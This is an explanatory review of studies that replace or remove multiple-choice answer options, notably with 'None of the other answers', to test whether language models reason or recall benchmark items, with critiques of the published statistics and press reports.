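# Altering Multiple-Choice Answer Options to Test Whether Language Models Reason

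## How multiple-choice items work and how researchers alter them

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. One of the most common ways to measure what a model can do is a multiple-choice test, in which developers give the model questions with several possible answers and count how often it picks the right one. The format comes from schools, and *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces it to a Kansas reading test of 1914. It is still popular for much the same reason as it was then, because anyone with an answer key can score it quickly.

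A model with a high score may have worked out the answers, seen the questions before, or picked up on clues in the options. To find out which, researchers change the answer options and compare the model's scores before and after.

### The parts of an item

An item, as test designers call a complete question, has a stem and a set of options. The stem poses the question. One option is correct and the others are distractors, wrong answers that ought to look plausible to someone who does not know the subject. For example:

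> What is the capital of Australia?
> A. Sydney
> B. Canberra
> C. Melbourne
> D. Perth

The correct option is B. Sydney makes a good distractor because many people take it for the capital.

Most of the studies alter items from MMLU, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from freely available online sources.

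Researchers used to have models score each option separately. Balepur and colleagues write that it later became standard to put the stem and all the options into a single prompt, the text that the model receives. Several of the alterations below depend on this, since an option such as "none of the other answers" is meaningless unless the prompt includes the other answers.

### Two ways to score a model

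A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then adds one of the likelier ones to its reply. Researchers can therefore look for the model's answer in either the probabilities or the written reply.

Researchers can read the probabilities of the letters before the model writes anything. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. They counted the most probable letter as the model's choice. Suppose that after the Canberra item a model gives the token "The" a probability of 40%, "B" 20% and "A" 10%. In conversation it would most likely begin its reply with "The", but this method compares only the letters, so the recorded answer is B. Researchers often put a few solved items before the question, typically five for MMLU,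 to make a bare letter more likely. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes a variant that compares the probabilities of the full options, letter and text together.

Researchers can also let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it, either by searching for a letter in a set phrase or by having a second model classify the reply. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, and it suits models that do not start with a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *My Answer is C* that a model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. The letter method can be badly wrong on such replies. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", whose first token can be mistaken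 for the answer A.

Extracting the answer from a model's reply can also fail. If researchers remove the correct option, a model might reply that the capital is Canberra and that Canberra is not on the list. That reply is true, but a program that searches for a letter finds none and marks it wrong.

According to Lambert in the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, written answers have been standard for finished chat models since about 2024. Letter probabilities were standard for models at an earlier stage of training, which could not always answer in a clean format. Written answers are nearly unavoidable when a model uses chain of thought, which is reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Researchers first prompted models to produce this text by including worked solutions, and soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect. Developers now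 train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, to produce a long chain of thought. The first token of such a reply is part of the reasoning, and the letter may come thousands of tokens later, so the probabilities at the start no longer show the model's answer.

### One item in eight forms

The table shows the Canberra item in its usual form and then in seven altered forms. A NOTA option is any option that means "none of the above" or "none of the other answers".

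| Form | What the model sees | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Stem; A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne, D Perth | B |
| NOTA as answer | Stem; A Sydney, B None of the other answers, C Melbourne, D Perth | B |
| NOTA as distractor | Stem; A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne, D None of the other answers | B |
| Correct option deleted | Stem; A Sydney, B Melbourne, C Perth | No option is right |
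| Order shuffled | Stem; A Perth, B Melbourne, C Sydney, D Canberra | D |
| Distractors added | Stem; A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne, D Perth, E Brisbane, F Adelaide, G Hobart | B |
| Stem withheld (choices-only test) | A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne, D Perth | B |
| Options withheld (free response) | Stem | "Canberra" |

Small decisions within each design affect what the scores mean. "None of the above" makes sense only at the bottom of a list, so *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses "None of the other answers", which works in any position. A NOTA distractor can replace another distractor, as in the table, or be added as a fifth option, which also lowers the chance of guessing correctly. Some items still have a correct answer after the original one is removed. For example, "Which of these cities has the most inhabitants?" has an answer among whatever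 cities remain, so researchers need to filter out such stems first.

When researchers delete the correct option, they also decide whether to let the model decline to choose. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced the correct option with meaningless characters and told the model that it could respond with "no answer". Without that instruction, the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong option.

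Four options can be arranged in 24 orders. Testing every order takes 24 runs per item, while rotating the list takes only four and still puts each option in each position once. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) includes a version of this method that takes the majority vote over all rotations. The same paper tests a compromise between multiple choice and free response, in which the model first writes an answer without seeing the options and a language model then matches that answer to one of them. Pure free response needs a grader who can tell whether a differently worded answer means the same as the correct option, and it doesn't work for a stem that begins "Which of these".

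### Shallow answering and reasoning

Researchers contrast reasoning with various shallow ways of getting an item right. The simplest is recalling the item itself. If the training data contained the Canberra question and its correct answer, a model may reproduce "B" or "Canberra" without using anything else it has learned about Australia. Researchers call the presence of test questions or their answers in training data "contamination."

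*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the term "contamination" to paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items, which a search for exact copies will miss. Contamination can happen by accident, when developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's own files or a blog post that works through its solutions. It can also happen in a later round of training that uses questions modelled on the benchmark. Some developers add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. MMLU was vulnerable from the start because its questions came from the open web. In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for finding flawed items, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) count an item as contaminated only if the question itself appears online, so a page that merely gives Canberra as the capital would not count.

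A model can also choose an answer by word association. "Canberra" often appears near "capital" and "Australia" in text, so a model that picked the option most strongly associated with the stem would get the item right without understanding what a capital is. Two cruder shortcuts are position bias, a preference for options in a certain place, such as the top of the list, and label bias, a preference for a certain letter, such as A. An ordinary shuffle changes an option's place and letter together, so researchers cannot use it to separate the two biases.

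The options can also contain cues. Canberra is the only one of the four cities that is not a state capital, so a model could pick it as the odd one out without the stem. A cue that lets a model pick the correct option without the ability the item should measure is called a shortcut.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) follows Allen Newell and Herbert Simon in defining reasoning as the manipulation of symbols to get from premises to a conclusion. In multiple-choice studies, the word covers two fairly modest procedures. In the first, a model derives the answer and then looks for it among the options. For example, one MMLU question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. A model that computes 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 should still be able to choose correctly if "none of the above" (NOTA) replaces 76. In the second procedure, a model checks each option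 against what it has learned and rejects the ones that fail.

A model can answer the Canberra item with only a little reasoning, by remembering the capital of Australia, noticing that it is missing and picking the NOTA option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues would still count this as more than recall, because the model has to rule out every other option and cannot just match the stem to a familiar answer.

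### The prediction behind the probes

None of these alterations changes the facts. Canberra is the capital of Australia whichever letter it appears under and however many distractors surround it. Researchers therefore predict that a model that reasons should score the same before and after the change. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this prediction when they altered medical exam questions for *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Because the clinical reasoning behind each question stays the same, they expected steady performance from a model that reasons, and they interpreted a drop as a sign of pattern matching. The prediction is disputed because an altered item may be harder or more confusing for reasons unrelated to recall.

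The approach has a precedent in software testing, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted in *Beyond Accuracy* to programs that process language, such as those that classify customers' tweets as positive or negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. In a directional test, the correct output moves in a known way. For example, adding an insult should not make the tweet count as more positive. Shuffling and extra distractors are invariance tests, as long as researchers track the text of the chosen option, not its letter. NOTA as answer is closer to a directional test, because the model now has to choose a different option, though its accuracy should stay the same.

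According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a model that has memorised a question should tend to repeat the old answer even after an edit that changes the question's meaning, whereas a reasoning model would adapt. When NOTA is the correct answer, a model that remembers "Canberra" won't find it among the options, but one that remembers only "B" will still be right if NOTA has taken Canberra's place. Researchers can close this loophole by also shuffling the options.

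The prediction also changes for some of the forms in the table. When researchers remove the stem, a model that depends on the question should drop to the level of guessing, so a score well above that level is suspicious. When they remove the options, even a good reasoner can't eliminate wrong answers, so its score should fall somewhat. When they delete the correct option, no letter is correct, so they count how often the model objects.

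A score that stays the same when the options are reordered also proves little by itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues question whether a model is reliable just because it answers an item correctly in every order, so they further alter the items it answers this way.

### Measuring a fall in accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. Blind guessing yields 25% on four-option items and 10% on ten-option items, which makes raw accuracy a poor guide when the number of options changes. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales it so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. For accuracy A and k options the formula is

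(A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 0.60 on four-option items becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47.

Suppose a model can answer half the items correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. With four options its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. With ten options it is 0.55, although the model's ability hasn't changed. The corrected score is 0.5 in both cases. The correction works only if the guesses are random, and a model that can rule out a few distractors will guess correctly more often than the formula assumes.

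k has to match the number of options in each item. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, nominally offers ten options, but Hugging Face forum user ekurtic noted in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of its questions have between three and nine.

Researchers also treat scores below chance differently. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation for a public ranking of models, sets them to zero. Sánchez Salido and colleagues, who use the same formula under the name Cohen's kappa, let them go negative, down to −1/3 with four options. Negative values are informative in NOTA experiments because a model that has learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer may avoid it and do worse than random guessing.

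Researchers can report a fall in accuracy in two ways. The absolute drop is the difference in percentage points, and the relative drop is that difference as a share of the original accuracy. If one model goes from 90% to 60% and another from 50% to 20%, both have an absolute drop of 30 points, but the relative drops are 33% and 60%. Neither measure shows that the second model's accuracy is now below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

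Published papers do not always distinguish relative drops from drops in percentage points. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report relative drops, calculated from raw accuracy because percentage changes make little sense on a scale where zero represents guessing. Bedi and colleagues also call their drops "relative" but report them in percentage points, so readers have to convert one set of figures before comparing the two.

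## Replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in general exams

In 2024 Wang, Zhao and colleagues applied the NOTA substitution to questions that models had answered correctly in every order of the options. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no model chose the NOTA option more than 48.5% of the time, even when the prompt included solved examples in which NOTA was right. In February 2025 Sánchez Salido and colleagues proposed the substitution as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation, and used it to test 16 models on two exams in two languages.

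### The argument for the substitution

A script replaces the text of the correct option with "None of the other answers" (NOTA) and leaves the stem and the distractors unchanged. The authors argue that the new correct option is not linked to the stem by wording or concepts, so a model can't find it by matching the stem to text it has seen. They also expect a model that relies on association to avoid NOTA options, because these are rarely correct in ordinary exams.

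A model that avoids NOTA options will lose accuracy after the substitution whether or not it had memorised the original item, which makes the results harder to interpret. The substitution also doesn't block every use of memory, since a model that has memorised "Canberra" as the answer can choose NOTA when Canberra is missing from the options.

### The exams and the prompts

One exam was MMLU, in English and in a professional Spanish translation. The other was UNED-Access 2024, a private set of 1,003 questions that Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*. The questions come from entrance exams that UNED, a Spanish distance-learning university, set between 2009 and 2022 for applicants over 25. They cover 11 subjects, and professional translators produced the English version.

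The researchers searched for options such as "all of the above", which clash with the substitution, and removed most of the items that had them. That left 13,346 MMLU items usable in both languages and 950 UNED items. This search misses items in which a distractor becomes the best remaining answer, and *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) estimates that about 20% of MMLU items are "best answer" questions.

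Each prompt included the subject of the question and an instruction to answer "only with the letter of the correct answer", but no solved examples or request for chain of thought.

### Results on MMLU and UNED-Access

All 16 models lost accuracy on both exams and in both languages. The table shows the results for eight of them on English MMLU. The last two columns give the published accuracies after the chance correction.

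| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative drop | Chance-corrected, before and after | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 17% | 0.63 to 0.47 | 26% |
| o3-mini | 0.89 | 0.65 | 27% | 0.85 to 0.53 | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.40 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.20 to 0.05 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.58 | 31% | 0.79 to 0.44 | 44% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.81 | 0.51 | 37% | 0.75 to 0.35 | 54% |
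| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.40 | 53% | 0.81 to 0.20 | 75% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.71 to 0.07 | 91% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.09 | 86% | 0.55 to −0.21 | More than all of it |

The mean relative drop was about 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports a similar drop, from about 63.2% to 28.5%. Newer models tended to lose less, but model size was a poor predictor of the drop. Mixtral-8x22B fell from 0.73 to 0.16 on English MMLU, while the smaller Mixtral-8x7B fell only from 0.68 to 0.29.

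The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, had the smallest relative drops on English MMLU. o3-mini was more accurate but DeepSeek was more robust, so Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggested that the best models on standard tests may not be the best at reasoning.

Their own results by subject cast doubt on that comparison. In elementary mathematics, DeepSeek's chance-corrected accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.64 after the substitution. A model that can work out that the right number is missing should do at least as well when the number is listed. The low first score probably reflects a problem with how the model answered or how the researchers extracted its letters. The prompt may be the cause, because it ended with the opening of a reply, "Letter of the correct answer:", which left little room for a model that writes its reasoning first. If the original score is too low, the drop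 after the substitution looks smaller than it is.

### Relative drops and lucky guesses

Llama-2-7B-Chat has the third-smallest relative drop in accuracy in the paper's ranking, just behind o3-mini and ahead of GPT-4o. It would rank first by absolute drop, at only 11 points, but it is one of the weakest models in the study, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Chance accuracy is 0.25, so Llama's fall from 0.40 to 0.29 after the substitution cut its margin above chance from 0.15 to 0.04, a loss of roughly three quarters. o3-mini's margin fell from 0.64 to 0.40, a loss of a little over a third. The two models have almost the same relative drop in raw accuracy, 27.5% and 27.0%, because raw accuracy includes lucky guesses. A program that picked letters at random would score 25% both times, so it would rank first by relative drop.

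Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both lost about three quarters of their above-chance score, although Claude's relative drop in accuracy was almost twice as large. Llama's apparent robustness also disappeared on the other exam, UNED-Access, where its accuracy fell by 50% in English and 69% in Spanish.

The share of above-chance score lost also has weaknesses. It exceeds 100% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and is unstable for weak models. If Llama had scored 0.31 instead of 0.29, its loss would have been 60% instead of 73%. It is safer to compare the two accuracies directly, alongside the chance level.

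### Scores below chance

Six of the 16 models scored below 25% on altered English MMLU, including GPT-3.5-Turbo (9%), Gemma-7B (7%) and Leniachat-Gemma-2B (3%), a small model built for Spanish. NOTA is the correct answer to every altered question, so these scores are how often each model picked it.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret scores this low as a sign that the models rely almost purely on memorisation, and add that the models probably learned in training that NOTA options are seldom right. The second explanation fits better, because a model that had only memorised the original answers would have to guess once they were gone, and would pick NOTA about a quarter of the time. A model that picks it 9% of the time over more than 13,000 items must systematically favour the distractors.

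A model could pass over a correct NOTA option because it avoids such options in general, or because the distractors share words and ideas with the stem and NOTA does not. Making the distractors irrelevant helps separate these two explanations. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) did this with lists in which "none of the above" was the only correct choice. When the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, models picked NOTA in 93% to 100% of lists. With the items' own distractors, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and only 7% to 37% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. These models did not avoid NOTA in general, but they passed over it when a wrong choice looked plausible. The older models in the MMLU experiment may have had both problems, and nobody has run the same control on them.

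Either tendency could also lower scores that stay above chance. Some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall to 0.40 may come from a reluctance to choose NOTA rather than from a lack of reasoning or a dependence on memorised answers. The experiment can't show how much, because NOTA is correct whenever it appears, so a model that always chose it would score 100%.

### Public and private exams

If models had memorised MMLU, replacing the correct answer should lower their scores more on MMLU than on an exam they have never seen. Scores fell by an average of 56.85% on MMLU and 49.78% on UNED-Access, each in its original language. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the seven-point gap as a sign of contamination.

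The exams also differ in subject and level, however. MMLU runs from elementary to professional level, while UNED-Access stays at university entrance level. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that, partly for these reasons, a direct comparison of published MMLU results with UNED-Access "is not adequate".

The drop varies widely by subject, even within the private exam. In the English version, o3-mini's chance-corrected accuracy stayed at 0.98 in mathematics and slipped from 0.96 to 0.90 in biology, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. On MMLU, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.96 in high school mathematics, but from 0.50 to −0.07 in professional law. A model that can calculate the answer can easily tell that it is missing, but it has much less basis for rejecting every option when the question requires a judgement between statements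 that are all partly defensible. An exam with more law and less mathematics would therefore produce a larger drop even without contamination.

The number of options also matters. Six of the 11 UNED subjects have three options per question instead of four, so models have fewer distractors to reject and a better chance of guessing right. A model that starts at 75% accuracy and ends up guessing has a relative drop of 67% with four options but 56% with three, a difference larger than the gap between the exams.

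Psychology questions make up about a quarter of the UNED questions, and almost all of them already had "None of the other answers" as a fourth option. The researchers deleted that option before making the substitution and discarded the questions where it was correct, but they kept all 1,003 original questions for the "before" score. The two UNED-Access scores therefore come from slightly different sets of questions, and many of the psychology questions had one fewer option after the change.

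A fairer comparison would match subjects and level. The 2024 paper identifies ten MMLU subjects that resemble the UNED exam, such as high school biology and high school macroeconomics. On those ten, o3-mini's mean chance-corrected accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.73, close to its fall from 0.89 to 0.68 on UNED-Access in English, so its drop is no longer larger on the public benchmark than on the private one. GPT-4o still drops more on the public benchmark, from about 0.80 to 0.47 on the matched subjects compared with 0.78 to 0.56 on UNED-Access. Contamination could explain this remaining gap, but so could the difference in the number of options.

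The private exam may also be contaminated. UNED does not usually release the answers, but Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues occasionally found copies online with the right answers highlighted in pen, probably from academies that coach candidates. They also suspected that similar questions recur from year to year.

The second argument for contamination concerns language. A model is more likely to have seen a question in its original language, so a model that depends on recall should lose more there than in translation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues state that this is what happened, but their own means point slightly the other way:

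| Exam | Mean relative drop in the original language | Mean relative drop in translation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.85% (English) | 58.43% (Spanish) |
| UNED-Access | 49.78% (Spanish) | 50.16% (English) |

Most models score higher on MMLU in English than in Spanish, but this is weak evidence of recall, since most models are also better at English. The drops differ by only 1.6 and 0.4 points, too little to support a conclusion in either direction.

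### Reasoning models and models that answer at once

Training to reason may have made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B more robust, but their small drops could also come from the long chain of thought they write before answering, whatever the prompt asks for. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were told to reply only with a letter, so they had to choose with almost no working. Some of their larger drops may come from that instruction rather than from the models. The authors acknowledge that a chain-of-thought prompt might have changed the results.

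To separate the two differences, researchers can test the same model with and without chain of thought. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *When No Answer Is Correct*, using questions about videos in which they replaced the correct option with "None of the above" (NOTA). Without chain of thought, eight of 11 models chose NOTA less than 25% of the time. The researchers then told two of the models to reason step by step about whether each option fitted the video. Qwen3-VL's NOTA rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, and InternVL3.5's from 13.6% to 25.7%. Neither model had gained any knowledge, and their accuracy on the original questions fell by two or three points. However, the prompt also told the models to check every option, as a NOTA item requires, so it did more than give them time to think.

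Elhady and colleagues found a less consistent effect on three versions of MMLU. They replaced a randomly chosen option with NOTA, so NOTA was correct on only some items. Across 14 models, the mean drop was 5.6 points for direct answers and 5.2 points with chain of thought, but results varied widely between models. Chain of thought cut the drop from 5.3 points to 1.7 for the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, but raised it from 6.9 points to 14.6 for the version without that training. Chain of thought seems to help mainly when a model has learned to use it, so the effects of training and working time are hard to separate even within one family of models.

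### Models of 2026

The models in the original experiment date from 2023 to early 2025. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest repeat on newer models, using reading comprehension instead of MMLU. The experiment took questions about long articles, removed those that models could answer without the article, and then deleted the correct option from two in five of the rest. Every question had "none of these" among its options.

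When "None of the other answers" (NOTA) replaced the correct option, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong answer 10% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 12% and Gemma 4 26B 34%. Older and smaller models did worse, up to 56% for Gemma 3 12B. All 11 models still chose NOTA more often than chance, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Strong models therefore no longer need a long chain of thought to notice that the correct answer is missing, at least when they are given the text.

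These models succeed partly because they choose NOTA readily, sometimes too often. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly picked "none of these" on 18% of the questions that included the correct answer, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 27%. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by contrast, chose NOTA too rarely.

Other results from 2026 vary widely with the task. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of forecasting how a conversation will develop, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53% to 99% on items where NOTA was correct. Even Mistral Nemo, a small model from 2024, scored 73% to 86%, and it wrongly chose NOTA on only 4% to 11% of the items that had a correct option. By comparison, the older Mistral-7B scored 18% on altered MMLU.

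In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found larger drops on finance questions. When NOTA replaced the correct option, GPT-5.1-mini's score fell from 89% to 68% in English and from 68% to 31% in Chinese. These questions also lacked a premise needed to solve them, so the result is a poor measure of the substitution alone. But the researchers checked the models' explanations as well as their answers, which the MMLU experiment did not do. GPT-OSS-120B chose NOTA on 89% of the English items but correctly named the missing premise on only 21%. On the other items where it chose NOTA, it answered correctly without identifying the reason, even though there was no correct option to recall.

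## The same substitution in medical exam questions

In the MMLU experiment, the models had to reply with a single letter, and no expert checked the altered questions. Bedi and colleagues changed both conditions in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with NOTA. A clinician then reviewed every altered question and confirmed that NOTA was the right answer in 68 of them.

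*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one of the items, about a newborn whose foot turns inward, a condition that usually resolves on its own. The correct option was "Reassurance". With that option removed, NOTA is correct only if every remaining option is wrong for this baby.

Six models answered the 68 items in both forms, with a prompt that asked for chain of thought. By the authors' rule, any fall in accuracy would suggest pattern matching. All six models fell:

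| Model | Original | With NOTA | Absolute drop in points (published 95% interval) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 (2.70 to 18.92) | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 (10.81 to 29.73) | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 (17.57 to 39.19) | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 (24.32 to 47.30) | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 (28.38 to 51.35) | 43.1% |
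| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 (27.03 to 51.35) | 47.3% |

The two reasoning models again lost the least accuracy, though this time the other models also wrote out their reasoning. Writing out reasoning before answering therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. But the study didn't test the models without chain of thought, so its results can't show how much chain of thought helped them.

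### Problems in the published statistics

The paper's table and text are inconsistent about the three models in the middle. In the text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops by 33.82 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash by 36.76 and GPT-4o by 26.47. Each drop in the table equals the difference between the two accuracies in its row, but the table identifies the models only by number and sorts the rows by size of drop, so it doesn't show which model belongs to which row. The order of these three is best treated as unknown.

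The confidence intervals have a different problem. According to the Methods section, the authors computed them by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the drop on many random resamples of the items. A drop on 68 items is always a multiple of 1/68, so the limits should fall on or close to such multiples. Every printed limit is instead a multiple of 1/74. For example, 2.70% is 2/74 and 18.92% is 14/74. The intervals probably come from an earlier version of the test with 74 items. (A note under the table attributes them to the McNemar test, which the Methods section uses only for p-values.)

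The McNemar test looks only at items whose result changed. If a model loses b items and gains c, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the chance of getting c or fewer heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. DeepSeek-R1 had a net loss of six items, but the paper doesn't report how many it lost and how many it gained:

| Items lost | Items gained | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
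| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |

Bedi and colleagues describe DeepSeek's decline as statistically significant. Under the exact test, it is significant only if the substitution did not lead the model to correctly answer any question it had previously missed. Even then, the p-value would be 0.03, above the threshold of about 0.008 required by a standard correction for testing six models.

The evidence for the other five drops is much stronger. o3-mini missed only three of the original items, so at worst it went from right to wrong on 14 items and from wrong to right on three, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-values for the remaining four are even further below the significance threshold. Most of these models clearly did worse on the altered items, but the evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is thin. The journal does not appear to have published a comment, an author reply or a correction on any of these points.

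### A third of the altered items failed the check

The clinician's check may matter more to other researchers than the accuracy figures. The clinician found that NOTA was not clearly the correct answer in 32 of the 100 items where it had been substituted mechanically. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 42%, and a second clinician might have judged some items differently.

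The paper doesn't give reasons for the rejections, but medical questions often ask for the most appropriate next step. Removing the best option can make the second-best one correct.

If a researcher had skipped the check and run all 100 items, a perfect doctor who chose the second-best treatment on the 32 defective items would have scored 68%. The researcher would have recorded a 32-point drop even though the doctor's reasoning was sound. That is almost as large as the third-largest drop in the table, which came from checked items only. The 32-point figure is an upper limit, since some of the rejected items may have been unclear rather than wrong. It would also be lower for subjects such as mathematics, where removing the correct answer leaves no second-best option. It could be just as high in law or literature, where defective items may account for some of the steep falls in the earlier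 exams.

The same doubt applies to *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the closest repetition on newer models. *CLEAR* made the substitution in three medical question sets and tested 17 models, but describes no expert check of the altered items. On MedQA, with three distractors and direct answers, GPT-4o fell from 88.2% to 59.0% and GPT-5.2 from 92.2% to 74.0%. If a third of these items were also defective, GPT-5.2 chose NOTA more often than a perfect doctor would have, so its 18-point drop would not be evidence of weak reasoning. The gap between the two models still suggests progress, because both faced the same items.

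Guo and colleagues also dispute that pattern matching fully explains such drops. They reworded the option that rejects all the others and tested it on difficult real cases from a medical journal. When that option was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time if it read "None of the Above", 25% of the time if it read "I don't know" and 20% if it read "I need assistance". The same answer was missing from each version, so a memory of it can't explain the differences. They suspect that training from human feedback makes models reluctant to give up authority, but they did not test this. A simpler reading is that "I don't know" is an odd choice for a model that has reached an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

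A smaller test from October 2026 shows that the problem persists in some current models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gave models 70 diagnostic cases with "None of the above" (NOTA) as the last option. GPT-6 Luna chose NOTA in only four of the 18 cases where that was the correct answer, and in none of the 52 where it was wrong. Another model, Laya, chose it in nine of the 18 but also in 32 of the 52. If the test had included only the 18 cases, Laya would have looked like the more careful model. Bedi and colleagues made NOTA correct in every altered item, so a general tendency to choose or avoid it could have shifted the models' scores, as in the MMLU experiment.

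### What the paper concluded and what the press reported

The paper's discussion is more cautious than its rule about pattern matching. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and conclude that the models have a "robustness gap" and are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. They recommend that doctors supervise any clinical use until models can maintain their performance in novel situations.

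Most press accounts went further than the study. The Decoder's headline, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, presents the study's interpretation as a result, though the article later says that models may have reasoning skills and apply them unreliably. The article also reports that chain of thought failed to help, but the study would have needed a run without chain of thought to show this.

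Dolan writes that performance sometimes fell by more than half, though the largest relative drop was 47%. Dolan's article takes the middle drops from the paper's text and The Decoder takes them from the table, so the two differ on whether Claude or GPT-4o did worse. In an interview for the article, Bedi compared the models to a student who aces practice tests but fails when the wording changes. Bedi added that 68 questions from one exam are not "the full picture" and that other tests of reasoning might reveal different strengths.

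The least accurate account is Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, a brief for journalists. It reports the drop in each model's correct answers as the number of questions the model got wrong, so DeepSeek appears to have missed six questions instead of 11, and Llama 26 instead of 39. It also says the researchers altered data that the chatbots searched, when they had altered the answer options.

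The claim that models merely match patterns fits the results poorly. DeepSeek-R1 chose NOTA on 57 of 68 items, far more often than guessing would produce, and it could not have done so by looking for a familiar answer. A drop in accuracy shows that something about the change hurt the model, but not that the model answered the other items without reasoning.

### Medical questions without any options

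Removing all the answer options also stops a model from recognising the correct one. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 clinical scenarios from MMLU-Pro. Without the options, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.7% to 88.9%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 86.4% to 80.9%.

Neither drop was statistically significant (p = 0.65 for Gemini and 0.07 for DeepSeek). The published error counts show that more results changed than the totals suggest. After the substitution, Gemini missed 11 questions it had originally answered correctly and got eight right that it had originally missed. For DeepSeek, the counts were 14 and five. With counts this small, the data are still compatible with a true drop of about seven points for Gemini.

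Several features of the study could have kept the drop small. The researchers ran both models through the web chat of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Without options, Gemini cited an average of 22.5 references per reply, so the models may have looked up the conditions, or even the questions, which are public. When the options were removed, the prompt also asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Clinicians on the author team judged whether free-text answers matched the key, and they accepted clear synonyms.

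On the other hand, the answer key may have made Gemini look worse than it was. The clinicians judged 17 of the 18 errors it made without options to be clinically reasonable answers that differed from the key. By that standard, only one of its 162 answers was clearly poor.

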